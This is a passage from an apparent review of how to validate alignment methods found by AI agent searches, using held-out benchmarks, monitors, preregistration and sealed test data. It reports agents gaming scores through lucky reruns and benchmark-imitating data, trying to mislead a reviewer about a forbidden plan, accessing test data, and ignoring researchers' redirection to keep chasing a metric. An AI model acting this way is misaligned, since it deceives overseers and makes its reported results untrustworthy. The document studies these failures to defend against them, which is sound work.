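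The deception search was one of ten, each for a different alignment failure. Agents in each search tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once (for some failures, separate parts of the same benchmark). A method's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved.

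The table combines the winning development scores from Chen and colleagues with a short description of each held-out benchmark.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed on the development set | What the held-out benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to lie |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
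| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, same benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games, same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 26% | Pushback over several turns |

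For each of the ten failures, the top method on its leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, although an untrained model is easy to beat and some held-out benchmarks were closely related to the development set.

As in the deception search, the held-out benchmarks were then used to select methods for the tests with Petri and with larger models. Nothing was selected on Petri. Under Petri, the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri's scenarios are new each time, so it has no fixed list of questions to leak. However, it still has recurring patterns, and the same Claude model both ran the conversations and judged them.

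More detailed Petri audits for two of the failures suggest that leading a leaderboard is weak evidence that a method is the best one. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The winner was clearly better than no training but no better than the one near the middle. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1.

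This pattern could come from inflated scores at the top of the leaderboard or from a real improvement on the benchmarks that makes no difference in Petri's conversations. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether progress flattens out.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. In another search for ways to reduce sycophancy, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winner beat the original search's winner on the development set but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. Anyone choosing by development score alone would have picked the wrong method. For power seeking, the same rule produced a much better method. With only one search of each kind, we can't tell whether requiring novelty affected either result.

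### Reruns and other cheating

After the searches finished, the researchers used a monitor to read the record of every attempt. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group.

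Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that one was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only what the monitor caught. It is also weak evidence about agents with stronger incentives, since Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Reruns were the only kind of cheating that worked. They require no access to test items, and an agent can describe them as replication, which is normally good practice. Scoring each model by the average of all its runs would remove the benefit.

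### What happened with only one benchmark

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered more than hiding the test items. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse.

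The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with three teams of eight agents. Each team worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

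No agent in these experiments had seen a test item, so most of the gains would probably have appeared again on a sealed set of further questions from the same benchmark. This is direct evidence that a sealed set needs questions from a different source.

### When Petri became the development set

Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which agents tried to fix ten failures at once in larger models, with Petri as the score to maximise. This made Petri a development set, so its results no longer provide independent evidence. For example, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is likely to be somewhat too high, because it is the highest of many scores on the audit that guided the search.

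The agents also submitted models that barely passed the checks for side effects. To stop the agents from making models safer by having them refuse everything, the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original did. In the search on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, the winner's over-refusal score was 1.015, slightly worse than the limit of 1.005, but it passed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.004. With 227 models submitted, some will pass such a check by luck, so a laboratory should repeat its side-effect checks on fresh data along with the main score.

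Measured against the three commitments, the study froze an unusual amount. The locked descriptions prevented agents from inventing an explanation afterwards, and the monitor's approval applied only to the exact code it had read. Petri served as a sealed test for the ten main searches, but the researchers did not publish a plan stating how large an improvement would count as success or how many audits they would run. A plan would also have made the comparison with human researchers easier to interpret. The agents' best methods beat the best of 30 human ideas on all seven failures that people worked on, but the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each score, while the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores.

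### Arcadia Impact's case studies

Arcadia Impact, an alignment research organisation, has looked more closely at what agents do during a search. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for around 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results to a shared leaderboard. The scores came from a "held-out" metric, but the agents saw them after every submission, so the data behind it served as a development set.

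The researchers also used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. An AI judge then rated how well the agent's goal matched the researchers' intention. Agents can give false answers, so their answers are weak evidence on their own, but the researchers could compare them with what the agents had submitted.

In one run, agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without damaging its general coherence. The check-ins showed that one agent had stopped using the public practice metric and was optimising the held-out one directly. Another had decided that the remaining differences were mostly noise and had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row. Yet the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought that the agents had stayed focused, so a rising score evidently doesn't show whether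 agents are still finding better methods.

In the run that went best, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They soon reached the maximum score, so the metric was no longer useful. They then invented harder tests and used them to find a better method. A repeat of the run went much the same way. The researchers think the agents did better work because they had no score left to improve. Two runs are not much evidence for this, and a metric written by the agents needs even more independent checking than one written by people.

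In the worst run, which also had the noisiest score, the agents had to collect evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and present it in a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and were resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky high grade. When the researchers asked them to go back to collecting evidence, the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A longer run with a different Claude model had the same problem, although some agents did useful work for a while. One of them went back to trying to maximise the score as soon as it lost first place.

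These are case studies, not controlled experiments, and none included a frozen method, a registered analysis plan or a sealed test. They are useful mainly because they show cheating that a score alone would not have revealed.

### Why some searches overfit and others did not

The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of overfitting. Bertran and colleagues split one pool of data at random into validation and holdout halves, so their holdout score shows whether a method works on more questions of the same kind. The single-benchmark experiments and the transfer tests check whether it works on a different kind of question, and a method can easily fail at that even if it scores well on the holdout half.

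A short description protects only against the first problem. On the maths task in the weak-to-strong study, agents noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. This rule is only a few words long, so it would fit in a 32-token description. Wen and colleagues report that such shortcuts also worked on their harder test questions from other sources. But the research was about learning from a weak teacher, and a model that follows this rule learns nothing from its teacher.

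The amount of noise also affects whether an agent gains more from looking for better ideas or from reruns. Bertran and colleagues had thousands of validation examples, and their agents could still find large improvements. The benchmarks in the August study averaged about 200 examples each, and Arcadia's blog posts had a single erratic grader. If a better idea can raise the score by ten points and a rerun by half a point, even an agent that cares only about its score should look for ideas. Reruns become more attractive late in a search, when the easy improvements are gone.

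Agents can be quite good at finding methods even when the scores they report are unreliable. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a tool that improves a language model's instructions by repeated trial and selection. On a task of sorting banking queries, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 10.5 points with 64 validation questions and by 4.6 points with 256. The true gain was no smaller with the smaller set. This fits the 2019 results on images, where the ranking of models was more reliable than their absolute scores.

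The design of the scorer seems to explain most of the remaining difference. Agents trained on the validation examples when they could read them, and used the scorer's replies to recover labels when they could submit individual predictions. In the August study, agents could do neither, and only reruns succeeded. However, the studies also used different tasks, instructions and versions of Claude, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

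Chen and colleagues could run an inexpensive experiment, scoring their winning deception method once on new MASK questions and comparing the result with its development score. A large drop would mean that the search had mostly exploited luck. If the score held up, the weak Petri result at the top of the leaderboard would more likely come from the difference between answering MASK questions honestly and being honest in a conversation.

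## Cases in which agent-found results were frozen and then scored

In a few projects from 2026, researchers froze what their agents had found and then scored it on data kept out of the search. Most of these projects are outside alignment research. Economics and finance are convenient for such tests because new data arrive every quarter or every trading day without anyone having to create them.

### Three searches for a better economic forecast

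Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran three agent searches on a forecasting problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average is notoriously hard to beat. Shin had earlier co-developed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality, but nobody had a good rule for choosing its two settings without knowing the outcome. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to find such a rule.

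All three searches began with the same script, and the agents could edit only that script. A fixed program scored each version on 65 quarters between 2000 and 2016, and a log recorded all 661 attempts. Shin assembled the data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and then scored the three final scripts on them. The table gives each method's typical forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The p-value is the chance of doing at least this well across all 36 quarters if the method were no better than the simple average.

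| Method | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.18 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.13 |
| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.85 |
| Average of up to six forecasters, from the earlier study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.24 |

Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their advantage over the simple average. The evidence that they are better at all is weak, since neither p-value is near the usual 0.05 threshold. If three useless methods each had an even chance of beating the average, at least two would do so half the time. At the same rate of improvement, Run 2 would need roughly twice as many quarters to reach 0.05, which would take until about 2035.

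Run 3's failure is more informative. Its errors were 19% below the average's on the search sample but 9% above on the holdout. Thirty-six quarters are too few to establish that Run 3 is worse than the average. But all three runs had the same model, instructions and approximate budget, and all three looked like clear improvements on the search sample, where Run 3 ranked above Run 1. A researcher who had run only Run 3's search could have published a 19% improvement. The failure also shows that the holdout could contradict the search, which would have been in doubt if all three runs had succeeded.

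According to the log, the agents drifted from the assignment. Shin had told them not to combine the earlier method with others, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if they got stuck. Run 2 abandoned the earlier method and ranked forecasters by recent accuracy. Run 3 stayed closest to the assigned question and failed. So the best frozen method doesn't answer Shin's question. Shin doesn't describe depositing a dated analysis plan, which would have had to specify whether such a method counts as a success.

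Shin's rule was to use the holdout for scoring only once, after the search, but he also scored six intermediate versions on it to learn which components mattered. This did not bias the three main results, because the final scripts were already fixed. The extra scores suggest that most of Run 2's gain came from one step, which corrects each forecast by 80% of the most recent error. Without that step, Run 2's relative error was 0.990. Anyone who builds on this finding will need data from later quarters to test it.

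A clean holdout also can't reveal a flaw in the scoring program. Shin's program gives each method the growth figures up to the previous quarter as statisticians later revised them, but a forecaster at the time would not have had those revisions. A method that relies on the latest error might benefit from the revised figures on the holdout as much as in the search. Claude may also have learned about growth between 2017 and 2025 from its training data. Shin acknowledges this second problem and calls the holdout a guardrail, not proof.

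### A portfolio rule that failed its registered test

Ryan (2026), in *Conformal Kelly*, made all three commitments, to freeze, register and score once, and got a bad result. Ryan, an independent researcher, studied how to divide money among eight exchange-traded funds. The Kelly criterion, a rule from betting theory, puts more money where expected return is high relative to variance. Ryan measured risk by the width of a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a fund's actual return 75% of the time.

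Ryan sealed the prices from 2022 onwards before an agent tried about 200 configurations on prices from 2016 to 2021. Before opening the sealed prices, he fixed two configurations by their Git hashes and registered ten metrics, nine comparison portfolios and the conclusion he would draw from each outcome. One comparison portfolio, made up of four stock funds chosen in hindsight, had beaten the agent's best configuration in development, and registering it prevented him from quietly dropping it. He also predicted in writing that growth would fall well below its development value. He ran the test once, on 30 July 2026.

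The growth of Ryan's main configuration fell from 28.5% a year in development to 8.5% in the final evaluation. That configuration borrowed almost as much as it owned, and these figures exclude the interest. An equal split among the eight funds earned 9.5% without borrowing. The two configurations took the last two places among eleven entries on both risk-adjusted measures. The prediction intervals contained the actual return 74.5% of the time, very close to the target. Under the registered rules, these results counted as a "partial refutation".

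Worse markets can't account for the whole drop. An equal split, with borrowing used to double the investment, trailed Ryan's main configuration by 7.2 points a year in development and beat it by 8.3 points in the sealed period. But the sealed period lasted only 2.7 years, and the 95% interval for that 8.3-point difference runs from a 30-point deficit to an 11-point lead for Ryan's configuration. The test therefore removes the evidence that the rule is better than an equal split, without showing that it is worse.

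The registration mattered most because it fixed which version of each configuration was primary. Ryan had also declared a secondary version of each, which traded on 13 more days at the end of the period. The secondary version of the main configuration grew by 11.5% a year and beat all three comparison portfolios registered as the bar for success, while the primary version beat only one. If Ryan had not named the primary version beforehand, he could have reported the secondary one and given a plausible technical reason.

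The plan had two weaknesses that a laboratory could easily repeat. Its outcomes overlapped, because a configuration that beat the modest portfolios but trailed the heavily borrowed ones, as the secondary version did, would count as both a confirmation and a partial refutation. The plan also judged the intervals by their average over the whole period. In a split by year that Ryan labels post hoc, the intervals contained the actual return only 59% of the time in 2022 and 84% of the time later. The two errors nearly cancelled out, and the entire loss fell in 2022. A deception method could likewise pass on average while failing badly under one kind of pressure, so its plan should set a minimum for each kind.

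Ryan wrote the plan, held the data and ran the test himself, and the registration is in a private repository, so readers have to trust him about the order of events, as he says. This is less worrying than if the configurations had done well, because people rarely have a reason to fake a failure. The fund prices were public, so the agent's language model could have learned during training how markets behaved in 2022. This is also less worrying here, because such knowledge would normally help, and the configurations still did poorly.

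### Withheld tests in DiscoveryAgent and EvalResearchBench

Other teams have frozen agents' work and scored it on hidden data without presenting this as a preregistered test. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents carry out analyses and a scientist can choose the next hypothesis between rounds. They evaluated it on two prediction tasks, withholding the test sets from the agents during research.

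In one task, the agents worked alone to build a model that sorts variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, into seven types. Their final model reached 86.2% accuracy, averaged over the types, compared with 83.6% for a model using features designed by experts and 85.1% for Kosmos, a rival AI system. The lead over the experts' features is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but the lead over Kosmos could be (p = 0.19). In the other task, a scientist steered the agents as they built a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. Only one of 106 published baselines did better than their model.

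At one point, agents gained access to test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues discovered this because they had recorded every action and used "audit agents" to check the complete record for errors. They found the round in which it had happened, restored the project to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and repeated the affected work. Human researchers don't have this remedy, since they can't forget a test result. It works only if somebody notices the leak and the people in charge haven't learned anything from the leaked data either.

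In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to build cheap tests that would rate AI models as expensive benchmarks do. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trial runs. It could try out questions on four models and see those models' scores on six established benchmarks. It then submitted at least 100 questions with grading code and weights. Zhang and colleagues froze the submission, ran it on the four models and nine hidden ones, and compared the results with the models' scores on the six visible benchmarks and eight hidden ones. They did not return the results to the agents for revision.

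Eight of the nine tests ran to completion. The test built by Claude Fable 5.1 agreed best with the visible benchmarks but came fourth on the hidden ones, while the test built by Grok 4.7 went from fourth to first. Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because each agent had only one attempt and the gaps were only a few points. Agreement didn't decline overall. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the eight tests averaged 17 on the visible benchmarks and 20 on the hidden ones. But the hidden benchmarks may have been easier to match, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents overfitted.

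The baseline was suitably demanding. Only four of the eight agent-built tests ranked models more accurately than 120 public questions drawn at random under quotas that people had set. A ninth test used up its scoring budget before it had rated every model, so the researchers reported it separately, with assumed values for 19 missing scores. A registered rule for missing answers would have settled beforehand how to handle them.

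### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A method can pass a sealed test even if the search added nothing, because the language model may have known a good method from the start. Ning and colleagues designed their Discovery Certification Protocol to detect this. It has three parts, which they call gates:

- The *improvement gate* is the sealed test itself, in which the lower bound on the gain must reach the smallest useful gain.
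- The *recovery gate* gives fresh agents the same model, tools, starting information and web pages, but none of the original agent's experimental results. If any of them matches the original score within a small tolerance, the claim fails.
- The *feedback gate*, which is optional, restarts agents from a saved point in the project. Some receive true results from their experiments and others receive uninformative messages, and the true results must lead to clearly better outcomes.

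In the deception search, applying the recovery gate would mean asking fresh agents to develop a training method without seeing any scores. If one of their methods did as well as the winner on the sealed set, the laboratory could not credit the winner's result to the 150 scored attempts.

In each of four main audits, 96 fresh agents tried and none succeeded. To see what this establishes, suppose each attempt has a chance p of success. The chance that all 96 fail is (1 − p)⁹⁶. The protocol allows a 1% risk of error here, so the upper bound is the value of p at which 96 failures would have a 1% chance:

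(1 − p)⁹⁶ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468

If the true chance of success were above 4.68%, a run of 96 failures would happen less than 1% of the time. The protocol requires this upper bound to be at most 5%, which takes at least 90 attempts. The calculation assumes independent attempts and applies only to the model, budget and instructions the agents had.

The claim also fails if even one agent succeeds, however low the bound is, so the gate is stricter than the 5% limit suggests. If p is 1%, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 96 agents succeeds, so most such claims would fail even though a fresh agent would almost never find the result.

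The 1% is one share of a total error budget of 5%. The protocol's other decisions can go wrong too, so Ning and colleagues divided the budget among them in advance:

| Decision | Share of the error budget |
|---|---|
| Is the improvement real? | 0.5% |
| Did each fresh agent match the original score or not? | 0.5% |
| Can the fresh agents carry out basic steps of the task? | 0.5% |
| How often do agents with uninformative messages match the score? | 0.5% |
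| How likely is a fresh agent to match the score? | 1% |
| Does true feedback help? | 1% |
| Are the uninformative messages really neutral? | 1% |

By the union bound, the chance of at least one error among the seven is at most 5%.

Two of the four audits used artificial problems (speeding up a database and tuning a simulated chemical process) and passed all three gates. The database audit took 504 sessions with a language model and cost about $61. The other two audits used real datasets on yacht design and radar signals. They passed the improvement and recovery gates, but their feedback results were inconclusive.

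The yacht audit shows how much a pass depends on the baseline. The agent had to complete a table giving the performance of 16 versions of a data analysis. It knew two values at the start, measured eight and predicted the remaining six. The result scored 0.768, compared with 0 for a baseline that knew only the two starting values. But the agent could have passed the improvement gate, which required a gain of 0.20, by filling in its eight measurements and guessing the average for the rest. That would have scored 0.299. The recovery gate also favoured the agent, because the fresh agents had to guess the eight values it had been allowed to measure. The best of them scored 0.464.

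Fresh agents that repeated the research often failed to match the original results. When 30 of them did the yacht task with true feedback, only nine reached the original score. For the radar task, 16 of 30 did. The sealed-test results for the frozen tables still stand, but a laboratory that reran the same agent on the yacht task would usually get a worse result.

Ning and colleagues collected all the records and ran the checks themselves. They issued no formal certificate because their protocol requires an independent body to hold the sealed test and countersign the result. The audits show that the checks can be run, but nobody outside the team has yet used them to judge a claim.

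### Registering a plan before the next model exists

An alternative to sealing the data is to wait for a model that nobody has been able to test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies in which a language model labels the data. Such studies are easy to p-hack because a researcher can try different prompts and settings until one gives the desired result. Under the proposed protocol, researchers develop the analysis on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

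The researchers tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. One was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which they took to be zero. The other was how often people ate less on the second of two days, using 100 pairs of food diaries in which the true answer was about half. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful p-hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as the one when the person ate less at least 53% of the time.

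The combinations, thresholds and eligible models were registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the last model before registration, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, testing on the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 p-hacks on the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (73%).

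The seven combinations in the preregistered result are those that worked on GPT 5.4, which was not among the earlier models listed in the registration. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say that it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but the choice of GPT 5.4 determines which seven cases they count. The choice makes little difference to the result. Starting from the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, gives five cases, and Grok 4.20 blocked all five.

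A bigger question is whether the combinations were p-hacks or just lucky. With 100 diary pairs, the share has to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. Of the 184 usable published results for the diaries, 44 reached the paper's threshold of 53%, but only two reached 59%. Combinations that had reached 53% on one model did so on the next in 27% of cases, hardly more than the 24% for all combinations. Searching for a biased prompt thus gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next model, as the protocol intends, but there may have been little real bias to carry over. The reviews are a better test, and there 12% of all results reached the threshold, compared with 26% for combinations that had worked on the previous model, so searching still roughly doubled the chance of a false result.

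Preregistration protects against false results because researchers must choose the combination before the model exists. Using a newer model would not have been enough on its own. On four of the six models released after the registration, at least one of the 11 combinations still produced a false result, which a researcher free to search could have found and reported. Even with preregistration, a researcher could register many combinations privately and publish only the one that worked. Registries can make this harder by flagging near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a delay.

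An alignment laboratory could adapt the idea by registering its deception recipe now and applying it to the first open model of a given size that another company releases later. The agents could not have tuned the recipe to that model, and nobody would have to keep the model hidden from them. They could still have tuned the recipe to the test questions, so the laboratory would also need a sealed set of questions. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a recipe can work on the original model and still not transfer to a new one.

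### How much a handful of cases can show

The forecasting and portfolio studies show that one person can carry out most of the procedure, and that the procedure can overturn an impressive development score. They can't be used to estimate how often agent-found results fail, because the researchers chose the problems and several of the papers exist mainly to present a protocol. A protocol paper can be published whether the method passes or fails, so these researchers had one less reason to hide failures, but this also makes them unlike a company with a product to defend. None of the projects had a comparison group that searched in the same way without a sealed test.

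The cases that test a method on later data also mix two causes of decline. A portfolio rule can do worse after 2021 because the agent picked a lucky configuration or because markets changed. Comparing it with simple portfolios over the same period removes the market's general rise or fall, but not a change in which strategies work. A sealed set drawn at random from the same pool as the development set would isolate the effect of luck. For deployment, the combined decline is often the more useful number, since users will always apply a method to newer data than the agents used to find it.

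We know of no alignment study that froze a method found by agents, registered an analysis plan and scored the method once on a sealed set. The ten-failure study by Chen and colleagues probably came closest, but it did not register a pass mark. Ding and Feng's greenhouse study had much stricter locks, but it did not test a method that agents found through a long search.

This gap may exist partly because fresh data is harder to get in alignment research. Shin only had to download figures that statisticians had already published, whereas an alignment laboratory needs somebody to write new situations in which a model might lie and keep them from its agents.

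## Who holds the sealed data

A laboratory that runs an agent search has to keep the new test cases from its staff as well as its agents, because staff with a copy could secretly run a method and register only a version that passed. But scoring a method requires putting it and the test cases on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can normally read both. This means laboratory staff can copy the test cases if the laboratory controls the computer, while an outside custodian in control of it can copy the method. The table compares five ways of handling this problem.

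| Arrangement | Who could leak the items | Who could check | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate server inside the laboratory | Staff who run the server, or managers who can order them to open it | Only the laboratory, unless it admits an auditor | The laboratory |
| Benchmark operator | The operator's staff, and any model provider that receives the items | The operator and any outside panel it appoints | Donors, sometimes including the developers under test |
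| Public body | Its staff and contractors | The body and its overseers | Taxpayers |
| Secure hardware or cryptography | Whoever wrote the items, or someone who breaks the protection | Both sides, by checking signed records | Whoever commissions the evaluation |
| Data that do not exist yet | Nobody, until someone creates the data | Anyone, if the source is public | Whoever collects or generates the data |

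### A separate server in the same laboratory

The easiest arrangement is to give the test items to colleagues who took no part in the search. The most detailed rules for this come from medicine, in FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Companies often test this software themselves, and they want to reuse labelled scans because these are scarce. The FDA discourages reuse once a company has retrained its algorithm, but it lists controls for companies that still want to do it.

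The company puts a "firewall" between its regulatory staff, who may see the test data, and its developers, who may see only summary results. It logs every access, with the person's name, the test conditions and the result. It draws each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing, and limits how often it uses any one case. It reports performance separately for cases it has used before and cases it has not.

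Reporting results on reused and new items separately directly tests for tuning. Suppose the deception method beats its baseline by 14 points on 500 reused items and by 6 points on 500 new ones. With the spread of 50 points assumed in the model plan, the standard error of the difference between the gains is about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 8 points.

Random drawing alone gives much less protection. If a laboratory draws 1,000 items from a fixed pool of 10,000 for each test, the second test will share about 100 items with the first. About 65% of the items in the eleventh test will have appeared in an earlier one. The pool has to grow, or there has to be a strict limit on how often each item is used.

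When a company holds its own sealed data, outsiders can't tell whether the log is complete. The FDA wants the audit trail to include results that the company never reported, and in a companion guidance it asks for a history of how the company has used its test databases. Both documents are non-binding, but the FDA can refuse to clear a product, which gives companies a reason to comply. The FDA may lose some of this leverage if it grants a petition to exempt several kinds of imaging software from premarket notification under certain conditions. It invited comments on the petition in December 2025 (FDA, 2025).

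An alignment laboratory that publishes a paper faces no comparable regulator. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* calls the general problem the "self-assessment trap", in which the people who built an algorithm also report how well it works, and treats outside data challenges as the remedy. Keeping the sealed data in-house seems good enough for deciding which method to develop further, but too weak to support a public claim.

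### Benchmark operators

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, keeps two hidden sets of puzzles, called Semi-Private and Private. It uses the Semi-Private set to test commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there, and it requires providers to agree not to retain them. It concedes that some leakage is still possible, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It uses the Private set for its contest, and only a few trusted people have access to that set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that systems that use the internet get Semi-Private puzzles so that the Private ones can't leak.

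For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) showed Semi-Private scores on the live leaderboard and planned to report Private set results "one time", after the contest closed. The contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the top score on the Private set was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). This is close to a large single-use evaluation. However, 24% is the highest of many final scores, so it probably slightly overstates how well the winning program would do on new puzzles.

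ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and Semi-Private tasks. If the gap between them narrows over time, the Semi-Private tasks may have leaked. This check is weak for ARC-AGI-2 because the two sets are about equally difficult, so a model trained on neither should show hardly any gap to begin with. The gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets, even without a leak.

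ARC Prize's donors include AI laboratories. Its policy bars sponsors from accessing the hidden sets or influencing testing, and requires staff with a personal interest in a laboratory to stay out of decisions about it. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but not each result.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, accepted much less separation from a funder when it built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the work, and the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying.

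Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, January 2025) reported that OpenAI's critics had seized on the affair.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch, wrote in a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even a written promise would leave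 a large gap, because a developer can score several versions of a model on the problems and release the best one without training on any of them.

Besiroglu described the holdout as unseen by OpenAI, but under the terms Epoch AI published, OpenAI receives the problem statements and only the solutions stay hidden. Hiding the solutions protects the test while the problems are too hard for anyone at OpenAI, or any of its models, to solve reliably. It would give almost no protection to a deception test, where each item is a situation in which a model might lie, because a laboratory that had the situations could run its own models on them and grade the answers with its own judge.

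Philanthropic funders can pay for test data instead of developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. That amount could pay for many test items.

### Public bodies

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US collection of scans that three professional societies set up in 2020 with federal money. It releases about 80% of its images and withholds the rest for testing. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023), one of whom works at the FDA, describe how it divides them in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*. A program sorts each incoming batch of patients into groups by age, race, sex and several other characteristics, then randomly withholds about a fifth of each group. A patient's scans are either all released or all withheld, so an algorithm trained on the released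 scans can't be tested on the same patients.

For each evaluation, MIDRC plans to draw a random sample of the withheld data suited to the algorithm's task and to return only summary results. By February 2025, MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies. Withholding a fifth of them would set aside over 110,000, enough for many separate samples. Evaluations with narrow questions would use up the withheld data faster, since only some of the scans are suitable for each.

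MIDRC has also run contests on cases it had not yet made public, separate from this reservoir. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which algorithms rated the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Participants could rehearse on 12 practice cases. They then tested their algorithms on 197 hidden validation cases, with scores shown on a leaderboard. For the final test, each participant submitted up to three finished algorithms in containers, and the organisers ran them on 814 other hidden cases. Nobody learned any score from this last set until the contest ended. People who had seen the test data or helped to label it could not compete for prizes.

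An alignment laboratory could copy this with little change, but it should decide beforehand which algorithm is primary. MIDRC ranked each participant by the best of their three algorithms, which biases the winning score upwards a little. The labels came from 22 volunteer radiologists, three for each hidden case, so the contest required far more expert time than its $50,000 in prize money suggests.

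The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a broader programme in 2026. Developers can voluntarily submit AI models for tests on data that were not available during training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The main attraction of a public custodian like NIST is that it has nothing to gain from a high score. But a public body chooses tests to suit its own mission, so it may have no suitable data for a laboratory with an unusual question about deception.

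A research group with no stake in the method can also hold the sealed data. *Real-world Independent Testing of e-ASPECTS Software (RITeS)* describes how researchers planned to compare a company's software for reading brain scans with expert readers. They fixed the analysis before unblinding the data. For a single alignment result, such a group is probably easier to arrange than a national programme.

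### Secure hardware and cryptography

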